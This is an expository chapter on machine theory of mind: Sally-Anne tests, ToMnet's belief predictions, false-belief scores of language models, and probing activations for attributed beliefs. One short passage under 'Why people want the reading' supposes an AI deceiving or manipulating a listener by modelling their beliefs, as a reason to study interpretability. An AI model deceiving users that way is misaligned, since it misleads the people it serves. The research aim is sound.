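# Reading the Beliefs That a Behaviour-Predicting Model Attributes to Other Agents

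## Models of other agents and the beliefs they attribute

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Some machine-learning systems now make similar predictions. A network that observes a simulated robot may predict its next move, and a language model that continues a story has to predict what a character will say. To do this well, such a system (the observer model) may have to represent the beliefs of the agent, person or character it is predicting (the target agent), including false ones. Finding out which beliefs an observer model attributes is hard because nobody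 writes them into the model or labels its internal representations.

Psychologists do not agree on how people attribute beliefs to others. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work and apply it to others. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own reasoning from there. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) lists another family of accounts, in which the brain has a specialised module for attributing beliefs. So there is no settled account of the human mechanism to compare a machine with.

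### The Sally-Anne task

The classic test is a short puppet play. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, where the marble no longer is. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran this version in 1985, adapting an earlier play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Of their 27 typically developing children, 23 answered correctly. Children under four mostly name the box.

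Psychologists call this a false-belief task. Something changes without the target agent seeing it, so the correct prediction follows from the agent's outdated belief. If Sally had stayed to watch, a child with no notion of belief could have passed by naming the marble's real location. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is, because a child who missed the move would answer "basket" simply from thinking the marble was still there.

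### Networks that watch and models that read

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an observer model built at DeepMind that learns by watching agents act. The agents were artificial and moved around small grid mazes, collecting objects. ToMnet received records of an agent's past behaviour and had to predict what the same agent would do in a new maze, such as its next step or the object it would end up taking. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, but many of the agents could see only a small window around themselves. To predict well, ToMnet therefore had to distinguish what was in its input from what the agent could have seen, without being given a description of the agents' field of view.

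Earlier researchers had mostly written their models of agents by hand, often as roughly rational planners with explicit goals and beliefs. The beliefs in such a model can be read directly from its variables. ToMnet instead represents an agent as a list of learned numbers, and in its basic form it outputs only predictions of behaviour. In tests, those predictions largely followed the agents' false beliefs, but the network had no output for the beliefs themselves.

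Language models learned from text instead. In their basic training, they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over enormous quantities of writing, much of which concerns people who do not know something. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of Little Red Riding Hood, who does not know that the wolf has eaten her grandmother and taken her place in bed. A model will predict the girl's next line better if it continues from her mistaken belief that the creature in the bed is her grandmother. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts amount to large training sets for theory of mind, though they add that nobody has yet mapped the exact mechanism. Children learn from stories too, but they also have pretend play, shared attention and conversations about what people want. Language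 models lack these and make up for it with several orders of magnitude more text.

A chat assistant is a language model with further training for conversation. Its target agent is often the person typing.

### Why a right answer leaves the attribution open

An observer model may correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket without attributing any belief to her, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer. Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014), in *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, changed the task to address this objection in infant research. An assistant and an experimenter showed each infant three boxes with pictures of toy blocks on them and a block in each. A fourth, identical box held a spoon. The experimenter was present when the spoon was revealed for half of the 36 infants, and out of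 the room for the other half. Later she reached for the fourth box without saying what she wanted, and the infant could hand her a block or a spoon.

Two thirds of the infants in each group gave the object that fitted her belief, which was the spoon if she had seen it and the block if she had not. The last-seen rule cannot produce this pattern, because she had never seen a block in that box. Explaining the results by rules requires two new rules for this task, or three in all with the Sally-Anne rule, whereas a single ability to attribute beliefs explains all the results. The design is more convincing than the data, because the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = .046) and was no longer significant (p = .092) when the researchers added back eleven infants who had chosen an object for themselves or their parents.

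The same reasoning applies to machines. If somebody tells Sally at the door that the marble is now in the box, the last-seen rule still predicts that she will look in the basket, while a model that tracks her belief should predict the box. Getting both versions right is better evidence that an observer model tracks beliefs than getting the original right many times.

Another worry with language models is that the test and its answer were in the training text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself.

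Hu and colleagues formalise the distinction. A person observes actions A and infers mental states M through a computation f. A model receives the same A and arrives at M′ through its own computation f′. A behavioural test checks whether M′ matches M, but not whether f′ resembles f. They think this explains much of the disagreement over language models. Michal Kosinski, for instance, found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, while Ullman found that small changes to such tasks made an earlier model fail. These results are compatible because the first concerns the model's answers and the second concerns the computation behind them. Later models cope better with such changes, but van Duijn and colleagues still describe the performance as brittle. For example, a model may give the false-belief answer to a story that resembles the classic test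 even though the character knows the truth.

Leslie (2000) notes that predicting where Sally will go requires both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. If she wanted to avoid the marble, she would stay away from the basket, even though she would still believe the marble was there. Many pairs of belief and desire fit any one action, so a predicted action is not enough to determine which pair the model attributed to the agent.

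### Looking inside: activations, heads and probes

Because the output alone doesn't settle what a model represents, researchers also examine activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one story to the next, so whatever the model represents about this particular Sally is in its activations.

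Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each word position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, to which every layer adds its output. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the word's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If h is the vector and F what a layer computes from it, then

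h(after the layer) = h(before) + F(h(before)).

Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so it can hold many pieces of information at once.

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Each head settles which earlier positions to draw on and, separately, what to copy from them. Without heads, a transformer could predict the next word only from the current one. At the end of "Sally will look for the marble in the", the current word is "the", which is no help in choosing between a basket and a box. Everything the model uses there about Sally, Anne and the marble has to arrive through attention heads. (Networks like ToMnet have activations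 too, but no text for heads to work on.)

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes it as a common way to connect a model's internal representations with properties that people can name. The label can be a whole proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers cites a network that had processed sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". Probes recovered from its activations whether the chest contained the key. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total is above a threshold. In symbols, it checks the sign of w·h + b. To probe for Sally's belief, a researcher would collect many stories, label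 each with what the character believes, fit the weights on some of the stories and test the probe on the rest.

Probes of this sort have recovered characters' beliefs from small language models, but high accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses that it does not show that the model depends on that information to produce an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself from raw story facts present in the activations. They therefore rank evidence about machine cognition by level: what the model does, what its activations encode, and whether changing the encoded information changes what it does. For theory of mind, they call the behavioural evidence extensive and the other two kinds sparse.

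### Four things to keep apart

The state of the world is that the marble is in the box, but Sally believes it is in the basket. The observer model may represent Sally as believing either, or may not represent her beliefs at all. Any belief it represents her as having is the attributed belief. A probe on the model's activations outputs "basket" or "box", and the person inspecting the model sees the attribution only through this readout.

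When everything works, Sally's belief, the attributed belief and the readout agree. They can differ in several ways. In every row below, the marble is in the box.

| What happens | Sally believes | Model attributes | Model predicts | Probe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tracks Sally's belief, probe reads it | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Model attributes the marble's real place to Sally | basket | box | box | box |
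| Probe has picked up the marble's real place | basket | basket | basket | box |
| Model uses the last-seen rule, probe works out the belief itself | basket | nothing | basket | basket |
| Sally peeked through the door, model missed it | box | basket | basket | basket |

A readout of "box" could mean that the model fails to separate Sally's beliefs from the state of the world, or that the probe misses the separation. The model's prediction shows which is the case, but it doesn't help with the three rows in which prediction and readout are both "basket". To distinguish real tracking from the last-seen rule, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the suspected belief inside the model and checking whether the prediction changes with it. Inspecting the model would not reveal the peek, because the probe correctly reads the model's mistaken picture of Sally, and only evidence about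 Sally herself could expose the mistake.

### Why people want the reading

A model can be wrong about what another agent believes without the error being visible in its output. Rabinowitz and colleagues found it hard to recover beliefs from ToMnet that did not immediately show in an agent's behaviour. A chat assistant might also represent a user as a nurse and leave out a dosage warning because a nurse would know it. Each sentence of the answer may be true, and a person checking the transcript would have no reason to suspect the assumption.

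To deliberately deceive or manipulate a listener, a speaker needs some representation of what the listener believes and how a given sentence would change it. Teaching and tact need such a representation too, so finding one is not a sign of bad intent. A false sentence in a transcript may be a lie or a mistake, and the words alone often do not show which. It would be more useful to find that the behaviour-predicting model represented the statement as false and the listener as likely to believe it.

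People also want machines they can understand. Elhage and colleagues point out that developers and users keep discovering capabilities in large models years after training, some of them harmful, and they hope that reverse engineering will let people anticipate such problems. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted an observer that describes artificial agents in terms people can use, rather than redesigning the agents to expose their internal states. For example, someone who watches a robot drive to an empty shelf would want to know that, according to the robot's information, the parcel is still there. Cuzzolin likewise argues that a machine theory of mind should explain why an agent acts as well as predict what it will do, and counts this as a benefit for AI safety. An explanation encoded in a model's activations is useful only once someone can read it.

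This section begins with behavioural tests of whether a model's predictions depend on what the target agent could know. It then covers training a model to report the beliefs it attributes, reading those beliefs with probes, and checking what the probes have measured. Next, it traces how a language model computes a character's belief and tests whether that mechanism is specific to beliefs. It ends with reading what a chat assistant assumes about its user and showing people those assumptions.

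## Testing whether predictions depend on what the other agent could know

Before examining an observer model's internals, a researcher can use its predictions to check whether it is likely to represent other agents' beliefs. If the model represents what Sally believes, its prediction of where she will search should change if she sees the marble move and stay the same if she doesn't. The check needs two versions of a scene that end with the marble in the same place and differ only in what Sally saw. A model that predicts the same search in both is not using her belief to predict her behaviour, even if a probe can decode that belief from its activations.

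### ToMnet's three networks

This check is easy to run in a simulated world because the experimenter decides what each agent can see. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran it on ToMnet in mazes of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and coloured objects.

ToMnet consists of three networks. The character network summarises what kind of agent this is. It reads records of the agent's past episodes, turns each record into a list of numbers and adds up the lists:

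e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

Here τ is the record of one episode (every state of the maze and every move the agent made) and f is the network. The mental-state network reads the episode now under way, up to the previous step:

e_mental = g(τ_now, e_char)

The prediction network combines both lists with the current state of the maze, x, and gives a probability to each possible action a, which is a step in one of four directions or staying put:

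π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

It also predicts which objects the agent will take and which squares it will visit later. The "mental-state network" is named for what it is hoped to represent. Training only requires e_mental to contain whatever information from the recent moves helps predict the next ones, and this need not include beliefs.

Each round of training uses a few of one agent's past episodes and the beginning of a new episode. The penalty for the action prediction is −log π̂(a), where a is the action the agent actually took, so it is small when ToMnet gave that action a high probability. The other predictions have their own penalties, and training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total. The next round uses another agent. ToMnet never receives an agent's identity or its rewards, so it has to learn how to characterise an unfamiliar agent from a handful of episodes,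 which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The weights come to hold what ToMnet has learned about agents in general, while the two lists hold what is particular to the current agent.

Both lists improved ToMnet's action predictions. On a mixed population of agents absent from its training data, the average penalty was 1.12 with neither list, 0.86 with the character list alone and 0.73 with both. A penalty of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% on the action taken, and 0.73 to 48%. Giving ToMnet another agent's character list raised the penalty to 1.69, higher than with neither list.

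### Swapping objects out of sight

For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents that could be mistaken about where objects were. They used reinforcement learning to train agents that earned one reward for reaching a subgoal and another for then taking their preferred object out of four. Each agent saw only the 5-by-5 window around itself, but it could remember what it had passed. Whenever an agent reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. An agent that saw the swap could react, but one that missed it carried on towards a place where its object might no longer be.

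ToMnet trained on 40 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 40 others from four past episodes of each. Variety was limited because each set came from only ten trained networks. The researchers made four versions of each network by relabelling the objects so that it preferred a different colour.

In a hand-built version of the Sally-Anne test, the agent sees its preferred blue object, has to walk away from it to reach a subgoal, and would normally turn back for it afterwards. The researchers varied the length of the walk so that the objects swapped places either in or out of the agent's view. They then measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back. The probability dropped sharply when the swap was in view and did not change when it was out of view. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though its own input showed every swap.

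A single hand-built scene could be a lucky case, so they also compared the agents' action probabilities with and without a swap across ordinary mazes. Call the two sets of probabilities P and Q, and their average M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if the swap makes no difference to the agent's behaviour. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches 1 if the actions the agent might take after the swap are all different from those it might take without it. For example, a swap that cuts the chance of stepping left from 0.9 to 0.1, with the remaining probability on one other move in both cases, gives a divergence of 0.53. The researchers calculated the divergence for the agents' real behaviour and for ToMnet's predictions, at each distance between agent and swap.

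The agents often reacted to swaps within two squares and never to more distant ones. ToMnet's predictions also became less sensitive to swaps as distance increased, but without a sharp cutoff, so it predicted some reaction to swaps that the agents could not have seen, as if they had a little knowledge that they lacked. It did rightly predict that agents who missed a swap would eventually correct their course.

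A fixed rule about distance could explain much of this, but not the results for agents with windows of different sizes. A swap three squares away is visible to an agent with a 9-by-9 window but not to one with a 3-by-3 window, and ToMnet had to infer the window size from past behaviour alone. It correctly predicted that such a swap would affect the behaviour of agents with the larger window more.

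Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where the objects stayed put, so it had no chance to learn a rule about swaps from examples. Its predictions in the swap test still had qualitatively the same shape, which was the result that surprised them most.

The model may still have learned the last-seen rule. In these mazes an agent finds out where an object is only by seeing it, so the rule always gives the same prediction as tracking the agent's belief. The experiment shows that the predictions depend on what the particular agent could see, which is enough to justify looking inside the model for a representation of that agent's belief.

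ToMnet had no output for beliefs, so researchers had to infer which beliefs it attributed to agents from its other predictions. Experimenters face a similar problem with infants in false-belief experiments. They cannot ask an infant where Sally thinks the marble is, so they record where the infant looks in anticipation, or whether the infant seems surprised. Researchers could detect a belief that ToMnet attributed to an agent only if the belief affected a predicted action, object or square. If an agent wants the blue object and has a false belief about the pink one, the false belief does not change its route, so the predictions are the same whether or not ToMnet attributes that belief to it. Rabinowitz and colleagues later added an output for beliefs.

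### Running the test on a language model

With a language model, the experimenter writes a story, stops before the last word and reads off the probabilities of the two candidate words. A common score is the difference between their logarithms:

log odds = log p(basket) − log p(box)

After Sally leaves the marble in the basket, the score should be positive if she doesn't see it being moved and negative if she does.

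Kosinski's stories follow this format. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of", and 100% to "popcorn" for what she sees when she opens it. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned 98% to the basket as the place where John thinks the cat is.

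In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed false-belief stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed it to them.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
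| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn, and Sam believes the friend | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

The error in the last row is hard to excuse, since Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suspects that a model trained on many Sally-Anne stories may pick up the pattern that people look for things in the wrong place. The answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 assigned 95% to chocolate when completing a sentence about what Sam believes, but 58% to popcorn when completing one about what she loves eating. An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate for the second sentence too.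 As far as Ullman could tell, the result changed between versions because of a stray double space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, nobody should call it 99% successful at multiplication, because a general method would have handled the larger numbers. This is a convincing argument that a model with such failures lacks a general method. It does not show which part of the method is missing, and that part may have nothing to do with beliefs.

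Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find where models fail. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Such a model could be able to attribute beliefs and still be wrong about what Sam saw.

Losing track of the facts has a similar effect. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, wrote a program that builds stories out of simple actions: people enter and leave rooms, move objects, tell each other things, or secretly watch. The program keeps a record of who knows what, so the correct answers do not depend on a language model. It then searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. It ranks each unfinished story s by

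f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far and h is lower when the story is more likely to meet the experimenter's requirements, such as a given number of characters. The search prefers low totals.

For the worst of 18 categories, accuracy was 9% for GPT-4o, which Sclar and colleagues queried in December 2024, and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are weak evidence about performance on ordinary stories, because the search was designed to find failures. GPT-4o still answered 61% of a random sample of belief questions correctly on the stories built to make it fail.

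Comparing two kinds of question about the same stories is more informative. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model could answer them by keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depended on the character. Much of its apparent difficulty with beliefs may therefore come from failing to remember who moved what.

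A carelessly built benchmark can also be too easy. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random, at least 78% of them contained no question on which the characters would disagree. A model could answer every question about those stories without distinguishing the characters' beliefs from the facts.

### Ruling out copying and recency

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, designed test items in which two common shortcuts give the wrong answer or an uneven score. In one item, Ben thinks that a cup is blue and Anna knows that it is really red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is blue. (This is a second-order belief, a belief about somebody's belief.)

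If the text mentioned only one colour, a model could pass by repeating it, without tracking what Anna or Ben thinks. Steele and colleagues ran this version on a model with 3 billion parameters, and it scored 0.94, which on its own would have looked like near-perfect theory of mind. When the text mentioned both colours, the same model scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from choosing between them at random, because it tended to name the cup's true colour. Children under four make a similar mistake when they name the box that really holds the marble.

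The second shortcut is to repeat the last colour mentioned. This works whenever the right colour comes last, so Steele and colleagues randomised the order of the clauses and scored the two orders separately. They call the difference between the scores the order gap. In one of their simpler items, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, Carol sees Anna but not Ben, and the model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87, but with an order gap of 0.28. Pythia-2.8b did about half as well when the painter Carol saw went first as when that painter went second. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases.

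The order gap can reveal position bias in a model that scored well on a similar test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on one form of the second-order task. On another form, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away, it scored between 0.57 and 0.65 with an order gap of 0.6 to 0.7, which means it was mostly choosing by position.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, scored 0.09 on the two-colour second-order items, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.94. But the base model got almost everything right when the prompt took it through Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of that belief. The improvement came partly from the prompt, which supplied the steps, but the model could evidently carry them out. A model that fails to attribute a belief when given one prompt may therefore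 still be able to do so when given another.

### What 41 open models do

Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, so the behaviour of models with public weights matters most here. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of these models from five families (Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5). In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the matching version, David is there when she moves it. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which also varied which location came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence was about where the character "thinks" the object is or where he looks for it.

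Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities according to what the character knew. The best, from the OLMo 2 13B group, chose the right location in 74.5% of passages. The average was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The 613 people who each read one passage scored 82.7%, so some of the errors probably come from the stories or from inattention. Models with ten times as many parameters were about eight percentage points more accurate on average. In a further test, seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all responded to the character's knowledge, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, all below the best smaller model.

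A model can respond to what David knows and still answer wrongly, because the log odds may shift without changing sign. It may give the fridge more probability when David saw the move than when he didn't, but still prefer the garage. Such a model has some information about what David knows, and a probe might well find it, but the information affects the prediction too weakly to change the answer.

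Trott and colleagues also found that models tended to favour the outdated location more after "thinks" than after "looks for", and that people did the same to about the same degree. One possible reason is that writers often use "he thinks" when he is wrong. This bias would raise a model's score on a test made up only of false-belief stories, which is a good reason to include versions in which the character saw everything, where the bias causes errors.

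### Whether predictions and stated beliefs agree

Unlike the original ToMnet, a language model can be asked what a character believes, but its answer may be only weakly related to its predictions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two are related, using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024.

The prompts described a man called Jason, who is in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and Jason cannot see inside. The prompts covered all 243 combinations of nine pairs of beliefs about the contents, three sets of likes and dislikes, and nine pairs of actual contents. Since the actual contents varied independently of Jason's beliefs, a model that based its predictions on the contents would make systematic mistakes. GPT-4o's predictions came closest to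 those of a simple rational planner that weighs beliefs, desires and distance. The task was fairly easy because that planner chooses the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o also predicted some of the cases in which Jason should walk to the basket.

Muchovej and colleagues then rewrote the room scenario as a film festival. Film genres replace fruit, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each situation in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival, so a model with one general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should treat the two alike. GPT-4o's action predictions in the two settings correlated at only .48. Its inferences from actions correlated at .78 for beliefs and .18 for desires.

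In the last test, Muchovej and colleagues showed GPT-4o what Jason did and asked it to infer what he believed. They then checked whether GPT-4o, given that belief, would predict the same action. A consistent model should nearly always do so, even if its assumptions about human psychology are odd. GPT-4o was less consistent than this in both settings. The researchers deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard, so it is unclear how consistent people would be, and they tested only one model. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a model's answer to "What does Jason believe?" as a report of the belief behind its predictions.

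### Newer models

Most of these scores are for models from 2022 to 2024, and the strongest models now handle the standard stories easily. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the painted-cup task of Steele and colleagues. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one where it really was. This held in all three versions of the task and at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned only 43% to the believed location in one version and about 77% in others.

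Results are less uniform on broader tests. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of explicit questions about beliefs, reports scores on false-belief tasks of 96.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 88.88 for GPT-5 and 54.74 for Llama-3.1 8B. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, treat success on the classic tasks as established and ask how the models achieve it.

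The leading models' scores are of limited help in reading attributed beliefs, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 and have to work with open models. Some open models with 7 billion parameters pass the painted-cup task in either order, while some larger ones get only about three in five of Trott and colleagues' passages right. A researcher planning to probe an open model therefore has to run the controlled test on that model, with the same kind of story and prompt that the probe will use.

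## Training a model to report the beliefs it attributes

Researchers can design an observer model to report the beliefs it attributes, so that nobody has to infer them from its predictions. It is hard to make sure that the predictions depend on the reported beliefs. A network could use one set of activations to predict where Sally will search and another to report her belief, and both outputs could be right without the report explaining the prediction.

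### Writing belief into the model

The most direct design makes belief a variable in equations the researcher writes by hand. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses this design to model how people infer what others think. Its method, Bayesian inverse planning, starts with a description of how an agent with given beliefs and desires would act, then works backwards from an observed action to the beliefs and desires that best explain it.

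In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. The campus has two parking spots for food trucks and three trucks that might come: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that he hoped for something better, and turning back suggests that the Lebanese truck wasn't it. The viewers therefore attributed to him a false belief about a truck that never appears in the animation.

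The model of Baker and colleagues gives much the same judgements, using Bayes' rule. Let S be the situation, P what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ its beliefs before and after perceiving it, D its desires and A its action. With B standing for B₀ and B₁ together,

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the factors are what the observer assumes beforehand, what the agent can see from where it stands, how it updates its beliefs, and how it acts on them. A belief is a set of probabilities over the possible arrangements of trucks. A desire is a number for how much the agent would value eating at each truck, and every step it walks subtracts a small amount from the total value. The model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so the agent mostly takes the best action but sometimes errs, though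 almost never when β is large.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues built a version in which the agent always knows the true state of the world. This version cannot represent the student's mistake about the Mexican truck, and it could not reproduce people's joint judgements of belief and desire.

The full model calculates its predicted action from B, so the belief it reports is the one it used to make the prediction. But somebody has to write down every possible world, what the agent can see and how it plans. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this becomes intractable as tasks and agents grow more complex, so they wanted ToMnet to learn its own model of agents.

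### One action, two explanations

Even a perfect calculation may not determine what an agent believes. Suppose an agent faces two boxes, one holding a marble and the other a ball. It wants one of the objects and has a belief about which box holds which. The observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each desire and each belief, and treats desire and belief as independent. With probability 0.9, the agent walks to the box it thinks holds the object it wants, and with probability 0.1 it walks to the other box. The observer sees it walk to the left box.

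| The agent wants | It believes the marble is | Probability before the walk | Chance of walking left | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marble | on the left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| marble | on the right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ball | on the left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ball | on the right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.5, the overall chance of walking left. The probability that the agent believes the marble is on the left is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the walk. If the observer knows that the agent wants the marble, only the top two rows remain, and the probability becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

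So the walk gives information only about the combination of belief and desire. More walks to the left would not help, because they would push the two unlikely rows towards zero and leave the other two at 0.5 each.

This limits what we can expect from a network trained only to predict behaviour. One observer model might represent this agent as wanting the marble and believing it is on the left, and another as wanting the ball and believing the ball is on the left. Both predict the same walk, so training does not favour either. Leslie's point that many pairs of belief and desire fit one action therefore applies to training the model as well as to inspecting it.

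Other evidence can resolve the ambiguity. If the agent has sought marbles in 80% of past episodes, the probability that it believes the marble is on the left rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. ToMnet gets this kind of evidence from its record of an agent's earlier episodes. The observer may also have seen the agent look into the boxes beforehand. If the agent opens the left box, finds the ball, and goes on to the right one, it evidently wanted the marble, and the probability that it had believed the marble was on the left is 0.9. The student's decision to turn back at the Lebanese truck is informative for the same reason.

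### Giving ToMnet an output for beliefs

A network can also learn to state beliefs from labelled examples, if labels are available. Rabinowitz and colleagues got theirs from the agents that ToMnet was observing. They gave each agent an extra output for the locations of the four objects and the subgoal. This output gave 122 probabilities for each of the five, one for every square of the 11-by-11 maze and one for the object being gone. During the agents' own training, the researchers trained this output to match the true locations. Since the agents saw only part of the maze, they could only estimate the locations from what they had seen so far, and an unseen swap left the estimate out of date.

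ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' visible behaviour. If b_k(s) is the probability that the agent gives to object k being at location s, and b̂_k(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it, the penalty is

L_belief = − Σ_k Σ_s b_k(s) log b̂_k(s)

The loss is lowest when ToMnet's probabilities match the agent's. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the blue object's old square, ToMnet minimises the loss by outputting 0.9 for that square too, wherever the object really is.

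The predictions were mostly right and followed the same pattern as ToMnet's action predictions. ToMnet predicted that agents would update their reported beliefs after swaps they could see, and that agents with larger windows would do so for more distant swaps. It also wrongly predicted that agents would update their beliefs slightly after swaps just out of sight.

Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels, which are the agents' own reports, may not reflect what guides the agents' actions. An agent's report and its action came from the same internal memory but through separate outputs, so the report had no influence on the action. The agent's movements might depend on other information in that memory, and ToMnet would still learn to predict the report.

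ToMnet has the same structure. Its action and belief predictions share most of a network and then branch, so overwriting the belief output would not change the predicted action. The belief output is therefore good evidence that ToMnet has the information needed to work out the agent's belief, but much weaker evidence that it uses this belief to predict the agent's next action.

Rabinowitz and colleagues expect the method to fail outside the laboratory for two other reasons. First, it needs access to the target agents' belief states during training, and people's belief states are not directly available. People's statements about their beliefs provide much sparser data, though the researchers suggest that a learner might start from its own mental states, to which it has some access. Second, the method assumes that the model can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world, whereas people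 work out what somebody believes about a particular thing when they need to. The researchers propose learning a compact summary of an agent's beliefs that could be queried in the same way.

That second problem is already large in the maze. A full account of an agent's beliefs about five objects would need a probability for each combination of locations, or about 27 billion numbers (122⁵). ToMnet outputs 610 numbers because it treats each object separately. This output cannot represent the belief that the blue and pink objects have either both stayed put or traded places, although an agent in this maze might well have reason to believe that.

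### Compressing what the model knows about an agent

Some of what ToMnet had learned about agents became readable without any labels. At first, Rabinowitz and colleagues could hardly make out any structure in the character list, ToMnet's eight-number summary of what kind of agent it was observing. When they cut the list to two numbers, ToMnet trained poorly.

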